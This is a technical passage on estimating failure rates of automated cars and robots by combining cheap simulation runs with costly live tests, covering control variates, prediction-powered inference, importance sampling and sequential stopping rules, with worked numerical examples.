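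estimate = *C* + *a* × (*L*_many − *L*_pairs)

*C* is the failure rate in the *n* high-fidelity tests, *L*_pairs is the model's failure rate on the same *n* crossings, and *L*_many is its failure rate on the *N* other crossings. The number *a* sets how strongly the model's results adjust the estimate.

The earlier validation example paired track and lightweight results for 100 crossings. The car failed in 14% of them on the track and 18% in the lightweight model. Suppose the model then predicts failure in 20% of 10,000 further crossings. The 100 paired crossings were therefore slightly easier than average, at least in the model, so the track figure of 14% is probably a little low. With *a* = 0.51, the estimate becomes 14% + 0.51 × (20% − 18%), or about 15%.

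The estimate stays centred on the true rate even if the model is badly biased. *L*_many and *L*_pairs both estimate the model's own failure rate, so the difference between them, multiplied by any fixed *a*, averages zero over many repetitions of the whole exercise. The estimate therefore has the same average as *C*, which is the car's true failure rate. This requires that both sets of crossings come from the same conditions and that the team choose *a* without using the paired results.

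The choice of *a* affects the random error. The estimate can be rearranged as (*C* − *a* × *L*_pairs) + *a* × *L*_many. The two parts come from separate runs, so their variances add:

variance = (σ_C² − 2*a* *r* σ_C σ_L + *a*² σ_L²)/*n* + *a*² σ_L²/*N*

Here σ_C and σ_L are the standard deviations of single costly and cheap results, and *r* is the correlation between paired results. Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives the best value:

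*a* = [*N*/(*N* + *n*)] × *r* σ_C/σ_L

Putting this back into the first formula gives

variance = (σ_C²/*n*) × [1 − *r*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)]

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for testing robots and automated cars. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance falls to (1 − *r*²) times its former value, so *n* live tests give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *r*²) live tests would alone.

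| Correlation *r* | 100 live tests are worth, with 100 extra cheap runs | With 1,000 | With unlimited cheap runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 196 | 917 | 5,025 |

The gain depends on *r*², so a moderate correlation helps little. Once *N* is ten times *n*, more runs of the lightweight model improve the estimate much only if the correlation is high. In the example with 100 pairs, *r* is 0.56, so combining the 100 track tests with the model runs gives an estimate about as precise as 145 track tests would give alone.

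This *r* is calculated from case-by-case results for one version of the system. The correlations near 0.9 that some robot simulators reach compare average success rates across several policies, so they can't be used in this formula. A simulator could rank policies perfectly and still not predict which attempts by one policy will fail.

### Rare failures

When results are pass or fail, the correlation depends on how often the live test and the model fail together. Suppose each fails in 1% of cases and both fail in 0.5%. The covariance is 0.005 − 0.01², or 0.0049, and each variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives *r* = 0.49, so 100 live tests combined with many model runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 132 live tests alone.

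Iyanda and Arief prove a simple rule for this situation. As failures become rarer, the share of the variance that remains approaches

1 − recall × precision

Recall is the share of real failures that the lightweight test also reports, and precision is the share of reported failures that are real. The benefit of using the lightweight test disappears if precision shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer.

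| Recall | Precision | 100 live tests are worth, at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 132 |
| 50% | 100% | 199 |
| 90% | 10% | 109 |
| 90% | 90% | 521 |

The third row describes a pessimistic model, which produces nine false alarms for each real failure it predicts. That many false alarms can be worthwhile when searching for faults, but not when estimating a rate, where false alarms and missed failures reduce the benefit equally. The second row matches the model from the start of this section if every failure that model predicts is real, since it then predicts half of the car's failures and produces no false alarms.

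A team can often get a more precise estimate from the same lightweight runs by using a measurement, such as the clearance, instead of a pass/fail result. According to Iyanda and Arief, the best control variate is the probability of failure given everything observed in the lightweight test. An estimate of this probability doesn't have to be calibrated, because the coefficient *a* corrects its scale.

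They tested the idea on overloads in an electricity network, using classifiers that predict an overload from readily available data such as temperature and load forecasts. At failure probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a weak classifier that used only one input reduced the variance of the estimate by about a quarter, and a stronger one reduced it by about 60%. With a 60% reduction, each costly run is as informative as 2.5 runs without the classifier. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the number of costly runs needed would fall from four million to 1.6 million, still far more than any track programme could carry out.

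### Prediction-powered inference

Setting *a* to 1 and rearranging the estimator gives

estimate = *L*_many + (*C* − *L*_pairs)

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for combining a few measurements with many machine-learning predictions. The bracket, called the rectifier, measures the average error in the lightweight model's results and corrects for it. If the model fails in 0.5% of cases and the car fails 0.5 percentage points more often than the model in the paired runs, the estimate is 1%.

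The method assumes that the pairs and the extra runs of the lightweight model come from the same conditions, and that nobody has fitted the predictor to the paired results. It makes no assumption about how accurate the predictions are. With *a* fixed at 1, a poor predictor can make the estimate less precise than the live tests alone. This happens when the difference between paired results varies more than the live results do. A later version, PPI++, estimates *a* from the data to avoid this. Researchers also use the method on text, with human ratings in place of live tests and automatic scores in place of lightweight runs, as in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026).

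### Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo

Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo uses the same estimator and also decides how to divide a budget between cheap and costly runs. For two models, the best number of cheap runs per costly run, including the paired ones, is

√[(cost of a costly run / cost of a cheap run) × *r*²/(1 − *r*²)]

Suppose a detailed simulation takes 120 seconds, the lightweight model takes one second, and the correlation between their results, *r*, is 0.9. The best ratio is then about 23 lightweight runs to each detailed run. In 24 hours, the team could run the detailed simulation 720 times, or run it 606 times together with 13,700 lightweight runs. The second plan would estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 2,700 detailed runs.

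The cheap runs take up part of the budget, so they must be cheap enough to justify their cost. Even at the best ratio, the mixture beats spending everything on costly runs only above a certain difference in cost:

| Correlation *r* | A costly run must cost at least |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 times as much as a cheap one |
| 0.7 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 14 times |
| 0.3 | 42 times |

In Sorokin and colleagues' pedestrian crossing, where the ratio was about two to one, even a correlation of 0.9 would not justify the mixture.

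The method also works with several lightweight models. Each adds its own correction, which averages to zero for the same reason as before, as *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) explains. A model's contribution depends on the other models used, according to the *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018). A second lightweight model that makes the same mistakes as the first therefore adds little.

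The calculation assumes that the team knows the costs and correlations in advance, and it treats the most detailed model as the truth. If that model is a simulation, the estimate is centred on the simulation's failure rate, and the team needs simulated runs paired with live tests to draw any conclusions about the car.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

The methods so far estimate one average. The Kennedy–O'Hagan model, which the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2000, predicts the costly result for every combination of conditions:

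costly result = scale × cheap result + discrepancy

The discrepancy is a Gaussian process, as in the equation Shahrooei and colleagues used to choose runs when searching for failures. To estimate a failure rate, the team converts each prediction into a probability of failure. Suppose the lightweight model predicts a clearance of 1.5 m, the scale is 0.9 and the discrepancy at that point is −0.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The predicted clearance is then 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.15 m. This is one standard deviation above the 1.0 m threshold, so the probability of failure is about 16%. The estimated failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the conditions of use.

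The high-fidelity tests don't have to be a random sample, so the team can place them where they are most informative, but it has to make stronger assumptions. The standard form assumes that the scale is constant, that the discrepancy is unrelated to the lightweight model's result and that it changes smoothly with the conditions. A coding error that affects only speeds between 41 and 44 km/h breaks the last assumption. If no high-fidelity test falls in that range, the statistical model will predict safe clearances there with too little uncertainty. A control variate estimate from random pairs would still be centred on the true rate, although a small sample could easily miss the error too.

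The model works best for smooth measurements and for finding where the simulator is wrong. Random pairs are safer for estimating a failure rate that has to support a release, because the estimate does not depend on the shape of the discrepancy.

### Results from driving and robotics

Luo, Yang and colleagues applied control variates to real driving logs from intersections, using a simulator's reconstruction of each scene. With 138 pairs of real and simulated scenes and 781 further simulated scenes, the method cut the variance of their estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. They calculate that the same precision without simulation would have required 807 real scenes. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 69.5%.

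These are unusually favourable conditions. The correlation for the intersections was 0.995, probably in part because each reconstructed scene contains the same road and traffic as the original. The closest distance is also a continuous quantity that can be measured in every scene, whereas a collision rate depends on rare events. On a public driving dataset, the researchers used simulations with traffic on fixed paths to estimate results with traffic that reacts. At intersections, the direct method reduced the variance by up to 22%. A learned function that predicted the reactive-traffic result from several fixed-path measurements increased the reduction to 35%.

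A third experiment, with a four-legged robot, had 200 pairs but a correlation of only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Training a learned function on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate. The paper equates the learned method's gain with 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't account for the pairs used in training.

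*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method for robot arms that uses prediction-powered inference with *a* = 1. Its three experiments with a real robot each used 60 pairs, with each attempt scored between 0 and 1.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Extra simulated cases | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
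| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.70 | 700 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 2,100 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 2,100 | None |

In the last row, the robot almost always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between paired scores varied twice as much as the real scores. A team should compare these two variances on its first pairs before running large numbers of simulations.

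In the first row, subtracting the simulated scores removed almost half of the variance but reduced the number of trials needed by a much smaller fraction. SureSim's intervals are valid for any sample size, which makes them wider than intervals that rely on a normal approximation. To raise the correlation, the researchers also averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, which required no extra real trials.

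When pairs are impossible to arrange, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on data from simulators, earlier software versions or other regions, and uses it as the control variate. The predictor needs only inputs that are cheap to collect, such as a camera image of the scene. For a driving policy trained in the United States and tested in Germany, this reduced the variance by 15% to 20%. For a new version of a policy, results from five earlier versions helped to reduce it by 38.4%. Both tests used simulation in place of real driving.

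The number of cheap samples probably limited the second result. The researchers had 200 evaluated scenes and only 257 others. They report that the cheap signals already correlated with the costly metric at about 0.83. At that correlation, the formula gives a variance reduction of 39% with 257 extra samples and 69% with an unlimited number.

### Tests from the wrong conditions

All these estimates are unreliable if the costly live tests don't represent the conditions of use. Suppose 90% of crossings happen in ordinary daylight, where the car fails 0.5% of the time, and 10% in low sun, where it fails 5.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1%. The lightweight model omits glare, so it fails 0.5% of the time in any light. If the team runs all its live tests in ordinary daylight, their failure rate matches the model's, and the combined estimate is centred on 0.5%. The live tests then appear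 to confirm the model's wrong answer. More daylight tests would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Luo, Yang and colleagues assume in their analysis that scenes are chosen at random, but acknowledge that real data collection often favours interesting or safety-critical ones. A team can still run more tests in low sun and weight the results to correct for this, as with the close cases when checking the model. The weighting requires a good estimate of how common low sun is and at least some tests in every group.

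The extra cheap runs must also come from the same conditions as the pairs. In SureSim's experiments, the pairs used about 120 real objects, while the extra simulations used a separate library of 3D models. In the second experiment, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the library. With *a* = 1, this difference lowers the estimate by nearly five percentage points. The reduction is correct if the library represents the objects the robot will meet, but if the library's objects are harder than those, it is an error that the confidence interval does not include. The researchers state that they assume the conditions are the same, and note that no large collection of matched real and virtual objects exists yet.

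### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately tests dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. Each result gets the weight

(probability of the case in use) / (probability of the case in the test plan)

Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1% of crossings and the car fails in 20% of those, but never in other weather. The true failure rate is then 0.2%, so the team would expect 0.4 failures in 200 random tests. If it runs half of the tests in heavy rain, it would expect 20 failures. Each rain result has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so 20 failures give an estimate of 20 × 0.02/200 = 0.2%, with much less random error than random testing.

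Test plans often rely on a lightweight model to identify dangerous conditions, and the model may miss some. Suppose another 1% of crossings happen in low sun and the system also fails in 20% of those, which makes the true rate 0.4%. The model omits glare, so the test plan gives low sun a probability of only 0.01%. There is a 98% chance that none of the 200 tests will be in low sun. In that case, the estimate will be about 0.2%, half the true rate, and its interval will not reflect the missing failures. If a low-sun test does happen and fails, its weight of 100 adds 50 percentage points to the estimate. If the plan excludes low sun entirely, running more tests cannot correct the error.

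The team can limit the effect of errors in the model by drawing some of the tests directly from the conditions of use. If it draws half of them this way, no weight can exceed 2, and about one test in 200 will take place in low sun. This makes testing somewhat less efficient when the model is right.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses importance sampling to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic. It makes other vehicles' manoeuvres more likely if they are both reasonably common and likely to cause a crash. It estimates how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash by using a model of human driving in place of the automated car. Because an automated car may fail in situations that people handle easily, such as driving past a poster of a pedestrian, the method includes an exploration term to reduce the effect of errors in that model.

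The probabilities of use can also be wrong. A later paper on the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), notes that a traffic model trained on ordinary driving may not produce dangerous events at realistic rates, because they are rare in the data. The paper therefore adds human errors, such as running a red light, and adjusts their frequency to match crash statistics. This adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes.

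### Too few pairs

The best value of *a* depends on the correlation, which a team must estimate from its pairs. *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* (Stanley, Coons and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects can often run only 5 to 20 pairs for this purpose. If ten pairs show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. Combined with the cheap runs, 100 costly tests could then give the same precision as anywhere from 102 to about 670 costly tests alone.

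A poorly estimated *a* can make the result worse than using the live tests alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with normally distributed results and unlimited cheap runs, adding the cheap runs helps only if their correlation with the live tests exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 102.

Using the same pairs to choose *a* and to calculate the estimate also introduces a small bias and makes the usual formula's intervals too narrow. In an experiment with protein data and a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 pairs contained the true value only 87% of the time. Badithela and colleagues found that control-variate intervals could miss the true average too often, especially when there were many simulated runs and the correlation was high.

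Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the pairs into two halves. The team calculates *a* from each half, uses it in the estimate for the other half, and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias but raises the break-even correlation for 20 pairs to 0.35. A team with few pairs can also fix *a* beforehand, for example at its value from the previous software release. An outdated *a* makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the pairs come from the current release.

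Rare failures make the correlation much harder to estimate. In the example where each test fails 1% of the time and half of the failures coincide, there is a 61% chance that 100 pairs contain no coinciding failure. The estimated correlation would then be zero or slightly negative, although the true value is 0.49. There is also a 37% chance that the car passes all 100 live tests. In that case, the usual formula gives an estimate of 0% and an interval of zero width, so the team needs a method that works for small samples.

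Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, propose a method that requires neither pairs nor a correlation. For every possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that rate before each live test. If the rate is correct, the gambler has no advantage and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out any rate whose gambler reaches 20 units.

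To test a rate of 10%, for instance, the gambler could choose a stake that multiplies the money by 1.1 after each pass and by 0.1 after each failure. Thirty-two passes in a row would bring the total to 21 units and rule out 10%. The simulators only help to choose the stakes, so inaccurate ones leave the interval wide but still valid. Accurate simulators narrow it because the money grows faster against wrong rates.

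Across simulated data and three kinds of robot test, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the other methods compared, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. The average excludes SureSim, which the researchers could apply to only one task. Some of the robot tests had no matching simulator, so the researchers used artificial distributions of results instead. The guarantee still requires the live tests to be random draws from the conditions of use. In the low-sun example, a gambler who sees only daylight tests would get an interval that is valid for daylight but could exclude the true overall rate of 1%.

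## Ordering the tests under a budget and deciding when to stop

A team with a fixed budget has to choose which test to run next and when to stop. It can start by listing the possible tests and noting each one's cost, its fidelity for the requirement being tested, and how much its result is likely to change the team's belief that the system meets that requirement.

The team can rule out some tests at the start. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) describes a method that assigns test cases to test benches by comparing the conditions in which each model is valid, the computing power it needs and its interfaces. The method excludes any bench that is invalid for the test case, however little computing power it needs.

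### Information per unit of cost

Entropy measures uncertainty about a yes/no question. If the team believes with probability *p* that the system meets a requirement, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the team is certain either way. The expected information from a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after the result.

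Bayes' rule gives the new belief. In terms of odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*), the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by

(probability of this result if the system meets the requirement) / (probability of this result if it does not)

For a test that is right 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

Suppose the requirement is that the car stops for a pedestrian at dusk, and the team's belief starts at 50%.

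| | Lightweight model | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Belief after a pass | 70% | 95% |
| Belief after a failure | 30% | 5% |
| Expected information | 0.12 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Cost | 1 | 20 |
| Information per unit of cost | 0.12 | 0.036 |

The lightweight model gives more than three times as much information per unit of cost as a live test. If its errors were independent from run to run, the team could repeat it until there were four more passes than failures, or four more failures than passes. That would take about nine runs on average and leave the team 97% sure, for less than half the cost of one live test.

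But if the model is wrong because it leaves out the camera's late detection at dusk, every run on this question will give the same result. After one pass, the belief is 70%, and a second run would add no information. A live test would still add 0.62 bits, so it is now the better choice despite its cost. The belief rises to 98% if the car passes the live test and drops to 11% if it fails.

Most models have both random and systematic errors. If a model is systematically wrong about one question in ten, no number of runs can raise a belief from 50% to above 90%.

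The ranking also depends on the costs. If the live test cost 6 instead of 20, the two tests would be about equally good value for the first run. A team should therefore measure its costs, as Shahrooei and colleagues did in their later study, and include staff time and track hire.

The starting belief can be higher or lower than 50%. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) also uses past results from similar vehicles, which it ranks below simulation in fidelity. These results are weak evidence, but using them takes almost no effort.

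Entropy does not measure consequences. A bit of information about the brakes matters more than a bit about the horn, so information per unit of cost is best used to compare tests of the same requirement.

When any failure would send the software back to the engineers, the team can save money by starting instead with the test that has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost. Suppose a lightweight test costs 1 and stops 10% of versions, while a track test costs 20 and independently stops 20%. Testing a version costs 19 on average if the lightweight test runs first, and 20.8 if the track test does.

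### One body of evidence

In US defence programmes, different organisations run the contractor, developmental and operational tests. Researchers from Purdue University, Virginia Tech and the Pentagon's operational test office argue that testers should treat all the results and models from these phases as one "body of evidence" about whether the system will succeed (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*). SERC, a research centre funded by the Department of Defense, acknowledges in a 2024 presentation that testers do not systematically collect or analyse evidence in this way, and lists redundant tests and gaps in knowledge among the consequences.

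One obstacle is that contractors often keep their training data and early test results private, and the government may be unable to share sensitive data of its own. The paper therefore recommends that contractors share summaries instead. Its example is a system that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. A map of the system's errors showed that most missed or misplaced detections were near the edge of the picture. An operational tester could use that map to plan flights in which targets enter from the side, without seeing the contractor's data.

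The paper also recommends that teams:

- document the fidelity of every model and test, such as the quality of the video or the drone's camera
- establish how the models and data sets relate to each other
- combine tests that had different levels of access to the system's internals
- develop methods for calculating a joint result.

The paper does not carry out such a calculation, but a simple one is possible with Bayes' rule. Suppose a contractor's simulation is right 70% of the time, a developmental test 80% and an operational test 95%, and the system passes all three. If the errors are independent, the odds that the system works rise from 1 to 1 to 7/3 × 4 × 19, or about 177 to 1, which is a belief of 99.4%. If the developmental test used the contractor's simulator and they share a blind spot, the contractor's result may add nothing. In that case the odds are 76 to 1 and the belief is 98.7%,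 so the chance of being wrong more than doubles. Testers can avoid this double counting only if they know which model produced each result.

Assessors of safety-critical software have the same difficulty. Littlewood and Wright note in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* that these assessors often combine test results, expert judgement and experience with similar systems rather informally.

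### The Purdue method for choosing a sequence

The Purdue group later developed a method for choosing the tests one at a time. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), it has four steps:

1. List the requirements and the ways the system could fail to meet them.
2. List the available models of the system and its surroundings, and how they differ.
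3. For each model, estimate the development cost and the probability that its results represent the system's real performance.
4. Choose the tests that give the highest utility, a score that trades the reduction in entropy against the cost.

After each test, the method updates the belief about each requirement with Bayes' rule and chooses again.

In *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this on the perception system of an automated car. YOLOv8, an object detector, had to find vehicles as the car drove through a roundabout simulated in the Unity game engine. The requirements included working in rain, in direct overhead sunlight and with 25% of the view randomly blocked. The simulations varied in realism, and the researchers calculated the cost of each from the number of pixels, the layers needed for the weather, and whether the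 video needed extra processing to block part of the view.

The research centre compared three ways of bringing the entropy below 0.1:

| Plan | Tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Highest fidelity only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random selection | 12 | 3.07 |

The method needed the most tests but cost 63% less than using only the highest fidelity and 48% less than random selection, because most of its tests were cheap. With a stricter entropy limit of 0.01, the cost reduction was 41%, according to the researchers' slides. For a single requirement, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to about 98.7% certainty, and 0.01 to about 99.9%. Entropy is equally low when the team is almost certain that the system fails, so reaching the limit does not show that the system passes.

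The trial usefully demonstrates the procedure but is weak evidence about savings in a real programme. Even the highest-fidelity test was a Unity simulation, so the trial had no live results for checking the assumed probabilities that the simulations represent reality. If those probabilities are too high, using the method will lead to too many cheap tests and premature confidence. The trial counted only computing costs, although the procedure's third step also requires development costs. The research centre recommends trying the method on a realistic acquisition programme.

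### Splitting the budget between physical and virtual tests

Böde, Büker and colleagues, in *Efficient Splitting of Test and Simulation Cases*, consider a team that uses physical tests only to validate a simulation and then uses the simulation to check the driving system. They start from a lower limit:

P(real system meets the requirements) ≥ P(system meets them in a valid model) × P(model is valid)

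The team estimates the first factor from *m* simulated runs and the second from *n* physical ones. If every run succeeds, the cheapest plan minimises

*c*ₛ*m* + *c*ᵥ*n*

subject to

(1 − δₛ)(1 − δᵥ) ≥ *X* and (1 − εₛ)(1 − εᵥ) ≥ *Y*

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ᵥ are the costs of a simulated run and a physical validation run. Each ε is the largest failure or invalidity rate consistent with the run results, and each δ is the chance that the true rate is higher. *X* is the required overall confidence, and *Y* is the required probability of meeting the requirements. More runs make ε smaller for a given δ.

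The researchers report savings of about 90% compared with purely physical testing, using illustrative costs of €10 per physical kilometre and €0.10 per simulated kilometre. They add that reusing the model for other systems would increase the savings.

Under the formula, the savings seem to come from reuse. Since both factors in each product are at most 1, the physical runs alone must satisfy 1 − δᵥ ≥ *X* and 1 − εᵥ ≥ *Y*. That takes at least as many failure-free physical runs as proving the system's performance directly to the same standard. For one system, simulation therefore saves nothing if physical runs cost the same in both approaches.

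Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Direct testing takes 2,995 live tests without a failure. If a simulated test costs a hundredth as much as a live one, a near-optimal split is about 3,470 live tests to validate the model and 48,400 simulated tests. The table gives the total cost in units of one live test.

| Systems checked with the same model | Live tests only | Validated model |
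|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 3,958 |
| 2 | 5,990 | 4,442 |
| 5 | 14,975 | 5,894 |
| 10 | 29,950 | 8,315 |

The model costs a third more than direct testing for the first system, recovers that extra cost with the second, and saves 72% by the tenth. Validation may also be cheaper than direct testing if an ordinary car with accurate sensors can record the traffic.

Testers can reuse a model of the surroundings only if it does not depend on the system under test. They can use a validated traffic model to test several driving systems, but a sensor model fitted to one camera may not work for another. Each system also needs its own simulated runs.

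The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out cases where the model is invalid but the real system still works. It is also optimistic, because Böde and colleagues count a model as valid if it can reproduce every real sequence and gives the same verdict on it, even if it produces those sequences with the wrong frequencies. A model that simulates heavy rain ten times too rarely would count as valid, although its estimated failure rate could be far too low.

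### The cost of building a model

Neither the cost function in the Purdue trial nor Böde and colleagues' formula includes the work of building a model and keeping it up to date. A team can include it with a simple calculation:

releases needed to break even = (building cost + validation cost) / (live-test savings per release − upkeep per release)

Suppose a model costs €60,000 to build and €30,000 to validate, with 60 track tests at €500 each. Upkeep, including new paired runs after each software change, costs €5,000 per release. If the model replaces 30 track tests per release, it saves €10,000 after upkeep, and the team recovers its initial €90,000 after nine releases. If it replaces only ten, upkeep cancels the saving and the team never recovers that money. These figures are invented, but a team can usually estimate its own to within a factor of two, which is often accurate enough to decide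 whether to build the model.

The team may be able to share the cost of a model with other users. The Defense Science Board's *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024) argues that digital engineering helps throughout a system's life, from setting requirements to maintenance. If designers need the same model, the test budget has to pay only for the extra validation and upkeep.

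Once the model exists, the team should ignore its building cost when choosing the next test, because they cannot get that money back. They should still count any upkeep the model needs before the next run.

It is better to skip the model and test live when:

- a few live tests would settle the question, as with the braking distance on a dry track
- the doubt concerns something nobody can model well, such as how a new camera copes with low sun
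- validating the model would take as many live tests as answering the question directly, and nobody will reuse the model
- live tests are cheap and safe, as they can be for a small robot in a laboratory.

Live testing can be too dangerous even when it would be cheaper. A team can't use real children to find out whether a car stops for them, so it has to use dummies, mixed reality or simulation.

### Stopping when another test isn't worth its cost

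A test is worth running only if some plausible result would change the decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the cost of the test.

Suppose a team is deciding whether to approve a software version for trials with safety drivers. Wrongly approving it would cost 5,000 units and wrongly holding it back would cost 1,000, so the team should approve it if they are more than 83% confident that it is good. A live test costs 20 units and is right 95% of the time.

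| Current belief | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Saving | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 54 | 46 | Yes |
| 98.8% | 60 | 52 | 8 | No, it costs more than it saves |
| 99.5% | 25 | 25 | 0 | No, it cannot change the decision |

In the last row, a failed test would lower the belief to 91%, which is still above 83%, so the team would approve the version anyway.

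Looking only one test ahead can make the team stop too soon. When the belief is 99.5%, two failures in a row would lower it to 36% and reverse the decision. A plan to run a second test only if the first one fails would save about 20 and cost about 21 on average, so it is not quite worthwhile here. It would be if the tests were slightly cheaper.

This calculation suits decisions whose losses can be recovered. When a live test exposes a dangerous fault, engineers have to repair it regardless of the expected loss, so the team needs a rule based on the failure rate instead.

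### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a rule for stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the error rates it can tolerate. After each test, it calculates

λ = (probability of all results so far at the unacceptable rate) / (probability of the same results at the acceptable rate)

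It rejects the system if λ reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it if λ falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the chance of rejecting an acceptable system, and β is the chance of accepting an unacceptable one.

With an acceptable failure rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 5%, and error rates of 5% each, the bounds on λ are 19 and 1/19. Each failure multiplies λ by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The team can accept the car after 72 passes with no failures, and each failure adds about 39 to the passes required. Two failures in the first eight tests are enough to reject it.

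A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 181 runs. The standard formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives an average of about 107 runs for the sequential test if the true failure rate is 1% and 64 if it is 5%. The real averages are somewhat higher, because a single failure often takes λ well past the upper bound. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of the two chosen failure rates.

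That proof does not cover failure rates between the two. A car that fails 2.5% of the time produces mixed evidence, and at such rates some designs take more runs on average than the fixed-size test. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent. If 72 runs of a lightweight model share one blind spot, they would cross the lower bound but provide less evidence about the car than 72 independent runs.

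The bounds remain valid when a team checks the results after every test, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval does not. A team that checks such an interval after every test and stops when it likes the result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions using a rule similar to that of Chen and Weng's gambler. Each trial scores both versions between 0 and 1. The evidence starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it by 1 + stake × (new score − old score). For a 5% error rate, the team stops and prefers the new version once the evidence reaches 20. If the stake is 0.5 and the new version always scores 0.4 higher, that takes 17 trials.

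The researchers tested the method on data from more than 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 detailed simulations. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks reduced the number of trials by up to 50% compared with the best sequential method for pass/fail results.

### After a failure, and when the budget runs out

When a test campaign ends with a failure, the engineers repair the fault and the team has to decide how long the next campaign should be. Repeating a campaign of the same length is less strict than it seems, because with enough attempts even a bad system will eventually pass. A car with a 5% chance of failing each test has a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. If the repairs achieve nothing, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 20 such campaigns.

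Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked on this problem for the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure if the team starts with no opinion about the rate. If a failure occurs, their rule sets the length of the next test by when it occurred:

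| Failure occurs on demand | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests poor software, so the next test is longer than the original. After a late failure, much of the earlier evidence still counts. The rule does not treat the repair as an improvement, but it does assume that the repair doesn't introduce a worse fault. This is reasonable for a small correction to conventional code but doubtful for a retrained neural network, so a team should not use passes from before retraining to justify a shorter next test.

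Some good systems will not pass within any realistic test budget. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) analyses how the number of real runs needed for approval depends on a system's safety margin, and notes that many safe candidates have too little margin to be certified in time. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that a car fails less than 5% of the time. A car that fails 1% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of meeting this standard in 59 tests. A car that fails 4% of the time needs about 1,300 tests for a roughly even chance.

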